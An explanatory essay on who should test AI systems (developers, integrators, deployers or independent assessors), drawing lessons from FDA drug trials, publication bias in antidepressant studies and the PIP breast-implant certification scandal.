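# Who should test AI systems: developers, integrators or independent assessors, and what medical testing can teach

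## Who can test an AI system and what makes a test credible

AI testing means finding out what an AI system does, how often it fails and how much harm a failure could cause. Companies test their systems before selling them, some customers test them before relying on them, and governments and independent researchers test a few. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that the large AI companies largely decide what gets tested, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. Medicine has had a similar problem for much longer. Makers of drugs and devices run most of the tests on their own products, but others set the rules and check the results.

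### One triage assistant, four parties

Suppose an AI laboratory trains a general-purpose language model, a system that answers questions in ordinary prose. A software firm uses it to build a triage assistant. Patients type in their symptoms, and the assistant advises them to stay at home, see a doctor or go to the emergency department. A hospital puts the assistant on its website. Somebody may later ask an outside body to check the assistant.

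The laboratory is the developer, the software firm is the integrator and the hospital is the deployer. The outside body is a third-party assessor, meaning it does not make, sell or use the system. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, a hospital that builds its own assistant on a bought-in model is both integrator and deployer.

The laboratory knows what data went into the model, which versions exist, how the model failed in earlier tests and what safeguards surround it, but it knows little about the hospital's patients. The software firm knows the instructions it wrote for the model and the use it had in mind, but it has to rely on what the laboratory says about the training. Only the hospital can find out what happened to the patients whom the assistant told to stay at home. The assessor starts with none of this information. Kalkar and colleagues call the developer's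 information upstream and the rest downstream, and they add that often nobody collects the downstream information.

An organization that has a system may also be unable to explain it. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside vendor for data about its own algorithmic system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency could not provide credible, complete or timely data.

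### The model, the product and the product in use

A tester can question the laboratory's model directly, examine the finished assistant with the firm's instructions and settings in place, or watch what happens when patients and nurses use it. These three kinds of test can give very different results.

Adding even one instruction can change a model's test score. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patient messages and scored whether each reply conveyed the right next step: ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a routine appointment or send the patient to urgent care. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models scored between 31.2 and 50.4 without added instructions, and between 46.9 and 63.4 with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. An integrator normally adds much more than one line, so the laboratory's score for the bare model is a poor guide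 to the product. Even with the instruction, only 33.5% of replies asked for more information when that was the right step.

The closest real case to testing the triage assistant as a finished product is a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 patient descriptions, varied details such as race and sex, and collected 960 replies. In 33 of 64 replies to clear emergencies (52%), the product recommended a doctor's visit within a day or two instead of the emergency department. But those 64 replies covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a diabetic crisis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers found no such error in a further 128 replies about textbook emergencies such as stroke. They suggest that the training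 data may have contained too few extreme cases, but that is upstream information, which they could not check from outside.

How well an AI system works also depends on the people using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three models and to 1,298 members of the British public, most of whom had one of those models to help them. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in less than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the gap may have changed. But neither of the usual laboratory tests, exam questions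 and simulated patients, predicted how real people would do. The experiment came closer to real use than those tests, but it was still controlled and used invented illnesses, and it did not observe the assistant at work in a hospital.

### Tests, audits and certificates

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of product checking, distinguishes between "test", "audit" and "certificate", which people often use interchangeably. A test determines some characteristic of an object by a set procedure. An audit gathers evidence and compares it with requirements fixed beforehand. A certificate is a third party's statement that the object meets the requirements. A declaration is the same statement issued by the maker.

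For the triage assistant, a test might consist of 500 patient messages and a count of the emergencies missed. An auditor might check whether the firm ran that test, whether the messages included any from parents of small children, and whether the count fell below an agreed limit. The auditor could repeat the test or just inspect the records. The certificate is the page the hospital keeps on file. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, stress that a test can support a statement like the certificate's but does not contain one.

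A certificate is only as useful as the requirement it certifies. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot that meets an electrical safety standard covering the cord but not the heating element. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports that the share of cases the tools rated as less urgent than they were ranged from 2% in one study to 17.2% in another. The lowest figure may partly reflect a narrower definition of such errors, tied to harm. An assistant could therefore pass under one definition and fail under the other while giving the same advice. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version, setting and users that the assessor examined, so a new model underneath the assistant would require a fresh review.

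### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC sorts assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the product, a second-party assessment from someone with a user's interest in it, and a third-party assessment from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The software firm in the example is therefore a first party when it tests its own assistant and a second party when it tests the laboratory's model before buying access.

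The labels are used inconsistently in practice. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as the first party. The standard also lists regulators that protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users. Writers on AI tend to count government testers as third parties. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes pre-release tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes as third-party assessment. Three advocacy groups whose comments appear in NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a US government report on AI accountability, use "second-party" for auditors whom the developer hires. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) requires only that assessors come from outside the team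 that designs, develops and deploys the system. The same hired auditor could therefore be a first, second or third party, depending on the definition. The tester's actual position is more useful to know than the label.

### Four conditions of a credible test

The tester needs access to the evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that the company usually has this access but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have neither. They propose four levels of assurance that show how far an auditor had to rely on the company's word. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

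Competent testers are hard to find because testing the triage assistant takes both engineering and medical skill. An engineer who can provoke a language model into errors may not recognise a dangerous asthma attack, and a doctor may not know how to provoke those errors. Kalkar and colleagues would add interviewing, risk analysis and knowledge of the local setting. They describe the current pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors.

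A tester also needs freedom from pressure over the result. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An auditor outside the software firm's control may still hope for next year's contract, and an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much such hopes matter. Employees face the pressure more directly. Brundage and colleagues mention safety teams being pushed to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. A hospital that has already announced its new AI assistant also has reason to prefer a favourable result.

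Suppliers of computing power and model access can also put pressure on an evaluator, and in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) include them among those who must not sway an independent one. They add that the evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests over time. Their example is a 2025 international exercise in which Kenya took part without controlling the test. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and Britain led the main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that the institute ran any of the models.

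Finally, a bad result has to have consequences. The laboratory can retrain the model, the firm can withdraw the assistant and the hospital can switch it off. An assessor can usually only report, unless a contract or a law gives the report force. California's 2026 law on licensed assessors, for instance, does not require anyone to use one. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) observes that internal tests change a system only as far as the results reach management and management cares. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the assessor retest after each repair. They would also allow "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, since a company could otherwise gain by withholding records.

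The conditions can conflict. Industry groups told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. The groups have an obvious interest in making this argument, but the mechanism is plausible, because everyone involved has more reason to avoid finding a bad result when its consequences are more serious.

### How much a pass should change a belief

Doctors use the likelihood ratio to measure how informative a test result is. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines it as the probability of a result in a patient with the disorder divided by the probability of the same result in a patient without it. For a safety test, the equivalent is P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe), the chance that a safe system passes divided by the chance that an unsafe one does. Multiplying a person's earlier odds that the system is safe by this ratio gives their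 odds after it passes.

Suppose the hospital starts out 80% sure that the assistant is safe. That is like drawing one system at random from 1,000, of which 800 are safe. A strict tester passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, so 760 safe and 20 unsafe systems pass, and about 97% of the systems that pass are safe. A lenient tester passes 99% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones, so 792 safe and 160 unsafe systems pass. Only about 83% of those are safe, so a pass from the lenient tester raises the hospital's confidence by just three percentage points.

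| Tester | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief in safety after a pass | Belief in safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 97% | 18% |
| Lenient | 99% | 80% | 1.24 | 83% | 17% |

The last column shows that a fail from the lenient tester is as strong a sign of an unsafe system as a fail from the strict tester, because the lenient tester hardly ever fails a safe system. So when a developer reports a serious fault in its own model, even people who would discount its clean results have good reason to believe it.

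A careful tester with too little access can produce a pass that is just as weak. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), a paper on checking AI-generated documents, describes a document with 40 claims, two of them false, and a checker who looks at five. By the paper's formula, the checker misses both errors 76% of the time. If sound documents always pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, which raises an 80% prior that the document is sound to 84%. A pass after checking 20 claims would raise it to 94%. The same arithmetic applies to an auditor who sees a small sample of a company's records.

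Rare dangers are even harder to test for, because the same clean result can be strong evidence about common failures and almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 hostile prompts that draws no harmful reply. That result is about 14 times as likely from a model that misbehaves once in 200 prompts as from one that misbehaves once in 100. But it is only 1.3 times as likely from a model that misbehaves once in 2,000 prompts as from one that misbehaves once in 1,000. (Kaur reports the inverse of this last ratio, 0.77, with the unsafe case in the numerator.)

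A pass is also weaker evidence if the software firm can hide failed tests. Suppose the firm can go to the strict tester three times and show the hospital only a pass. If the attempts are independent, an unsafe assistant's chance of getting at least one pass rises from 10% to 27%, and the ratio falls from 9.5 to 3.7, even though the tester has done nothing wrong.

Access and competence improve the ratio by making an unsafe system less likely to pass, and pressure over the result makes it worse. The ratio doesn't include consequences, but even an excellent test protects nobody if the hospital keeps using an assistant that failed it. The data needed to calculate the ratio are hard to get. To learn how often a tester passes unsafe systems, someone has to give that tester systems with known faults and count how many pass. Safety is also rarely a yes-or-no property, and it depends on the patients.

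### The case for each party

The developer has the deepest access to the model and can fix a fault before anyone else encounters it. NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, accordingly describes outside assessment as a way to confirm and supplement developers' own work.

The integrator knows what the product is for, and it can test the model, instructions and safeguards together before a sale.

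The deployer can test the assistant on its own patients, with its own staff, and can stop using it the same day.

A third-party assessor neither sells the AI system nor has to justify buying it. An assessor that works with several companies can also compare them, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and notice a shared weakness that each company alone would think was unique to its own system.

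## Drug trials: the maker runs the tests and a public agency checks them

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it on people, and it normally arranges and pays for those tests itself. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry funds 70% of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, sets the rules, checks the evidence and decides whether the drug may go on sale, but it seldom runs trials itself.

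### Permission to test on people

Suppose a company has a new antidepressant that looks promising in animals. The company is the trials' sponsor, so it initiates them and takes responsibility for them. Before any volunteer takes the drug, the company sends the FDA the animal results and a plan for the human trials. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, as they stood in June 2026, the trial can begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. The FDA can impose a hold if the volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, if the doctors running the trial lack the right training or if the company has given them misleading information about the drug.

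An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, also has to approve the trial. Its job is to protect the volunteers' rights, safety and well-being. Doctors at hospitals and clinics then give the drug to patients and record what happens.

The trials usually come in three phases. Phase 1 involves about 20 to 80 people and shows how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in up to several hundred patients with the disease, and phase 3 tests this again in several hundred to several thousand. From phase 2 onwards, the FDA can block a trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its stated objectives, so it can reject a bad test before anyone has a result to defend. The company may ignore the agency's other comments on a trial plan.

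The company can hand much of this work to a contract research organisation, which may design the trial, choose and monitor the doctors, evaluate their reports and prepare the documents for the FDA. The contractor brings staff and experience, but it works for the company, so the trial is still not a third-party assessment.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Before the trial starts, the company writes a protocol that names the primary endpoint, the measure used to judge whether the trial succeeded. For an antidepressant, this might be the change in patients' scores on a depression scale after eight weeks. The protocol also sets out how the company will collect and analyse the data. FDA has the protocol on file, so the company cannot later switch to whichever measure came out well.

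Companies have a strong incentive to switch endpoints, because switching can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure. If the company records 12 independent measures, the chance that at least one of them looks good is 46%. Real measures of depression overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a company free to choose its endpoint would still find that useless drugs appeared to work much more than 5% of the time.

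The company also enters the trial in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, so outsiders can see that the trial exists even if nobody publishes the result.

A computer assigns each patient at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment, often a placebo, so that only chance makes the groups differ at the start. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received which, so a doctor who hopes the drug works does not know which patients to score generously. Blinding is especially useful in depression trials, where the result depends on a doctor's rating or the patient's own account.

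### A committee that sees the results before the company does

Blinding makes it harder to notice that a drug is harming people while the trial is still running. A single case is enough to reveal some harms. But older patients have heart attacks with or without the drug, so only a comparison of the two groups would show that the drug causes more of them. If the company's staff made that comparison halfway through, they would also learn whether the drug was working, and they might change the trial in response.

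Many sponsors therefore appoint a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who examine the results by treatment group at intervals. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its figures should normally see these comparisons. The committee discusses them in a closed session. If it has no concerns, its report to the sponsor can be one sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed, which reveals almost nothing about how the drug is doing.

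The sponsor sets up this committee and pays its members. The FDA considers them independent if they have no other role in running the trial and no significant ties to the sponsor apart from that pay. It warns against defining independence too strictly, because the researchers who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make drugs for it.

The committee can only advise, and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. But if the committee warns of serious harm, the sponsor must investigate, and must tell FDA if the drug may be responsible. Sponsors have to appoint a committee only for some emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, though FDA strongly recommends one wherever patients are at risk of death or serious illness.

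### The agency's own analysis and its power to refuse

When the trials are over, the company applies for approval. It has to report the results using the methods it fixed in advance and include the raw data. FDA's statisticians then run their own analyses of those data, as Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. Inspectors can visit the hospitals to compare patients' records with the company's figures, and they can also inspect the factory.

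An FDA refusal has force because a company may not sell or advertise a drug that is still under investigation. The agency turns down an application by sending a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complains in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that FDA sends too many of these letters about drugs that ultimately deserve approval. It names manufacturing problems as a leading cause, even where the clinical data are strong. The complaint is at least evidence that FDA does refuse applications, and that its reasons can go beyond the trial results.

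Approval covers a stated use, such as treating major depression in adults. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but a company that wants to add one to the label must support it with new evidence. Trials for that purpose fall under the same rules.

Companies must also report harms during the trials. The sponsor must investigate all the safety information it receives and tell FDA about a suspected reaction within 15 days of determining that it is reportable. Under the eCFR rules, such a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, which removes one reason to withhold it.

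Reporting continues after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no case will appear in a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people. The FDA can add a warning to the label or withdraw the drug if later reports justify it. Companies run further trials of approved drugs, but Oostrom notes that these also supply marketing material. Merck's chief scientist described one trial of the painkiller Vioxx as among the company's "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

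### The same trials in FDA's files and in the journals

FDA receives the results of all the later-stage trials behind an application, whereas doctors rely mostly on what appears in journals. Turner and colleagues used this difference to measure how much the safeguards matter. For 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004, they recorded the agency's verdict on each trial and searched for a matching journal article. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of FDA's reviews that their colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests.

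The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, meaning that the drug beat the placebo on the endpoint fixed in advance. All but one of these were published in a journal. Of the 36 trials the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as successes. A doctor who read every published article would have seen 48 of 51 trials reported as positive (94%), while the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%).

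In each of the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on its primary endpoint and the article highlighted a different, favorable result. Nine omitted the failed result. Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, which express the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%.

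Both accounts covered the same company-sponsored trials. They differed because the journals allowed trials to be left out or their endpoints changed, and the FDA did not. The study could not establish who was responsible, since companies may have withheld results or editors may have rejected them. It also covered only approved drugs and measured their benefits, not their side effects.

Public registration gives outsiders part of the information that FDA already had. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and in 2005 registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law then required registration for many trials and a public database of results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner,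 Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Judged positive by FDA | 38 | 15 |
| – published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Judged negative or questionable by FDA | 36 | 15 |
| – published as such | 3 | 7 |
| – published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| – not published | 22 | 6 |
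| Effect size in FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported openly rose from about a tenth to nearly half. (The 2022 paper gives the older figure as 4 of 37, while the original study gives 3 of 36.) A journal report of success also became better evidence that FDA had judged the trial positive. Among the older drugs, journals were 3.2 times as likely to report success for a trial that FDA judged positive as for one that it did not. Among the newer drugs, this likelihood ratio was 7.5, although it depends on just two misreported trials, both of desvenlafaxine. Those trials appeared only in a combined article, which used a different method for handling dropouts and reported a significant benefit.

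Registration may not be the only cause of the improvement. Lawsuits and earlier research had already drawn attention to antidepressants, and Turner and colleagues note that the government had left more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law uncollected. The remaining exaggeration also depends on the method used to measure it. When the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the effect size for the newer drugs was 0.33 in both sources.

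Five of the six unpublished trials tested a single drug, vilazodone. Journals published its two positive trials but none of its five negative ones, so its effect size was 0.28 in the journals, compared with 0.16 in FDA's data. FDA knew about all seven trials and still approved the drug in January 2011, despite its small effect. Doctors could tell from the approval that FDA thought the drug worked, but they had to read the agency's review to learn how modest the benefit was.

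### Does the funder change the result?

Antidepressants could be an unusual case, but *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covers medicine more widely. This systematic review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, brings together 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The results are risk ratios, where 1 means that sponsored studies were as likely as the others to have a given feature.

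Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 other studies were favourable, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For harms the ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers and the interval was 0.64 to 2.93, so it is unclear whether sponsorship affects findings on harms. Cochrane's reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

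Poor technique does not seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, with a ratio of 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50), and the review found no difference in how well the studies randomised patients or followed them up. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). Cochrane concludes that the standard checklists for bias do not detect whatever makes sponsored studies more favourable. An assessor who checked only whether a company followed good procedure could miss it too.

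Drugs might look better in company-funded trials for the innocent reason that companies pay for trials of better drugs. Companies might also compare their drugs with weak competitors. Oostrom accounted for both possibilities by studying psychiatric drugs that different funders had tested against the same alternatives. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs studied, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

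Most of this gap came from which trials were published. It shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and sponsored trials looked much like the others in length, dose and type of patient. The gap was also smaller after journals began to require trial registration in 2005, although other practices were changing at the same time. If hidden results account for most of the bias, a regulator can remove much of it while leaving the company in charge of the trials. The FDA should also be harder to mislead than a doctor, because it sees trials that journals never publish. But some of the gap remained unexplained, and Oostrom could not rule out differences in trial design that the data did not record.

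Few outsiders can repeat the FDA's check of the raw data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. In 123 of them (30%), only industry analysts handled the data. Just five made their data available to others, and the remaining 404 offered either no access or some other route to it. The results favoured the sponsor in 364 trials (89%), but that figure is a poor measure of bias, since doctors have more reason to cite a trial of a treatment that works.

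### Who pays the agency

The FDA gets much of the money for reviewing drugs from the companies whose drugs it reviews. Congress allowed the agency to charge them fees in 1992, when it passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. An application with clinical data costs $4,600,753 in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The fee programme's base revenue for that year is about $1.5 billion.

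The fees were a response to slow reviews. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says reviews took an average of more than 29 months in 1992, and that the median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for urgent ones. The extra money plausibly helped, but this before-and-after comparison can't show that the fees caused the whole improvement, as the Chamber claims, especially since it compares an average with a median.

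Critics argue that the fees make FDA dependent on industry. An agency that needs companies' money may start to treat them as customers, value speed over caution and hesitate to refuse a drug. The fee law has to be renewed every five years, and the present version expires in September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency and industry negotiate its terms, including performance goals for reviews. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that by November 2026 they had agreed on terms for 2028 to 2032. The Chamber's complaint about too many refusals comes from a letter about this renewal. Any industry may lobby its regulator, but the fee law gives drug companies a regular occasion to do so when the agency has a large budget at stake.

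Defenders reply that companies cannot choose their reviewer. A company cannot take its application to a more lenient American agency, and it pays the application fee before it knows the decision. FDA's income also depends little on any one application. The agency calculates the total it needs and sets its fees accordingly. According to the Federal Register, application fees supply 20% of the fee revenue, and annual programme fees supply the rest. By law, fees may supplement congressional funding but not replace it.

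This reply is convincing about individual decisions, because a reviewer who rejects a drug does not lose a client. Kalkar and colleagues point out that AI companies, by contrast, typically invite or hire their outside evaluators. The reply is weaker against the charge that industry influences the agency as a whole. Drug companies cannot buy an approval with their fees, but together they can bargain over how quickly FDA works, and a reviewer with less time may miss something. European makers of medical devices have more direct influence, since they choose the body that certifies their products.

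## Medical devices: private certifiers paid by the manufacturer

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a new medical device may go on sale. In the European Union, makers of all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU state to assess them. Many notified bodies are private companies. The manufacturer chooses one, signs a contract with it and pays its fees, so the manufacturer is a customer of the body that decides whether to certify its device.

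### How a device gets its European certificate

A company that makes silicone breast implants starts by working out the implant's risk class, which determines how much outside checking the law requires. Class I covers simple products such as wheelchairs, whose makers mostly declare for themselves that the products comply. Classes IIa and IIb carry more risk, and class III, the highest, includes breast implants and pacemakers. Software that helps doctors make a diagnosis normally falls into class IIa or above, so it needs a notified body too.

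The company then compiles a technical file describing the implant's design and materials, with the risk analysis, test results and clinical evidence. The company runs the tests itself or pays a laboratory to run them. The notified body reads the file and audits the company's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making implants, checking the finished ones and handling complaints. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues certificates, and the company can put the CE mark on its product. The certificates last up to five years, and the notified body returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit.

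Much of the certifiers' work is checking documents and procedures, on the assumption that a company with good procedures will make good implants. That assumption is reasonable for a careless company, because its records will usually show the problem, but much weaker for a dishonest one, because it can record procedures it doesn't follow.

### The American routes

*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) describes three main routes through the FDA. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which is the closest to the procedure for drugs because the company has to show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. A new kind of device with low to moderate risk can go through De Novo review. The 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, is for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already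 on the market, known as the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

A device that passes De Novo review or receives 510(k) clearance can become a predicate for later devices. For example, the maker of a 2026 product that looks for bleeding in brain scans might compare it with a 2024 product, which was compared with one from 2021. Each comparison may be sound, but the 2026 maker never has to show that finding these bleeds by software helps patients. If the evidence for the 2021 product was thin, the later products have the same weakness.

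Since the late 1990s, the FDA has also accredited outside organisations to review some 510(k) applications, though not those for the highest-risk devices. The manufacturer picks a reviewer and pays it, much as in Europe. But the reviewer only recommends a decision, and the FDA makes the final one.

| Route | What the manufacturer has to show | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
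| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness | FDA | FDA |
| De Novo | Acceptable risk for a new kind of device | FDA | FDA |
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | FDA | FDA |
| 510(k) with accredited review | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | Reviewer hired by the manufacturer | FDA |
| EU certification | Compliance with EU requirements | Notified body hired by the manufacturer | The same notified body |

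If an accredited American reviewer is too generous to its clients, the FDA may reject its recommendations. A European notified body faces no routine outside check on each certificate. National authorities supervise it, but they mostly examine how it works and a sample of its files.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, and TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, PIP engaged TÜV to assess its quality system for design, manufacture and final inspection, and to examine the design file for its implants. TÜV approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, after breast implants had moved into class III, it also certified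 the design of PIP's silicone implant. The design file named a gel supplied by NuSil as the filling.

By then PIP had been cheating for more than a year. From October 2002 it filled many of its implants with an unapproved silicone gel intended for industrial use. Its employees hid the gel whenever they learned that an audit was coming. A commercial court in Toulon found that TÜV had warned PIP's management before each of its roughly annual visits and had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis.

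Patients and a public inspector brought the fraud to light. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that doctors had noticed abnormally high rupture rates. On 16 and 17 March 2010, the French health products agency inspected PIP and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the file. TÜV suspended its certificates later that month. About 300,000 women in 65 countries are thought to have received the implants, and the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. In 2016 a French court convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

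Nevertheless, TÜV had access to a strong clue for years. PIP deleted its purchases of the industrial gel from its purchasing database but did not falsify the entries for NuSil gel. Those entries fell sharply from 2002, and there were none in 2004, although PIP made about 20,000 of the implants that year. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit.

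TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) presents the company as another victim of a sophisticated fraud and argues that the company's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products. In court, TÜV added that matching gel to implants was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many materials for many products and an auditor would have had to separate out the NuSil orders and allow for stocks and cancellations. TÜV also pointed to an official report that put the rupture rate at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers' silicone implants. The rate rose only at the end of 2009.

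PIP's purchases of gel from NuSil fell sharply and then stopped for a whole year. A single low year could have meant that PIP was using up old stock, but a year without any purchases called for an explanation. The French courts noted that TÜV could simply have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a ruling in a parallel case, describes how auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary found large and recurring faults in sterilisation, incident monitoring and complaint handling, but played them down in their reports and recommended that PIP keep its certification. The auditors also grew steadily closer to the company. The fee may have encouraged this, but auditors who visit the same people for years can become friendly with them whoever pays. Paying auditors from a common pool, as an experiment in Gujarat did, would not by itself prevent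 that.

### What the courts expected of a certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German judges asked the EU's highest court what the law at the time, a 1993 directive, had required of TÜV.

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices, but it left each country to decide when patients could claim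 compensation.

National courts had already disagreed about that. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, every German court that ruled on PIP before the case reached Luxembourg rejected TÜV's liability. In France, the Toulon court held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. The 2018 ruling applied the Schmitt judgment, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains. In a separate group of claims, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV's liability and admitted the claims of 13,456 women, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It did not admit the claims of 6,205 others whose documents did not prove that they had the certified model.

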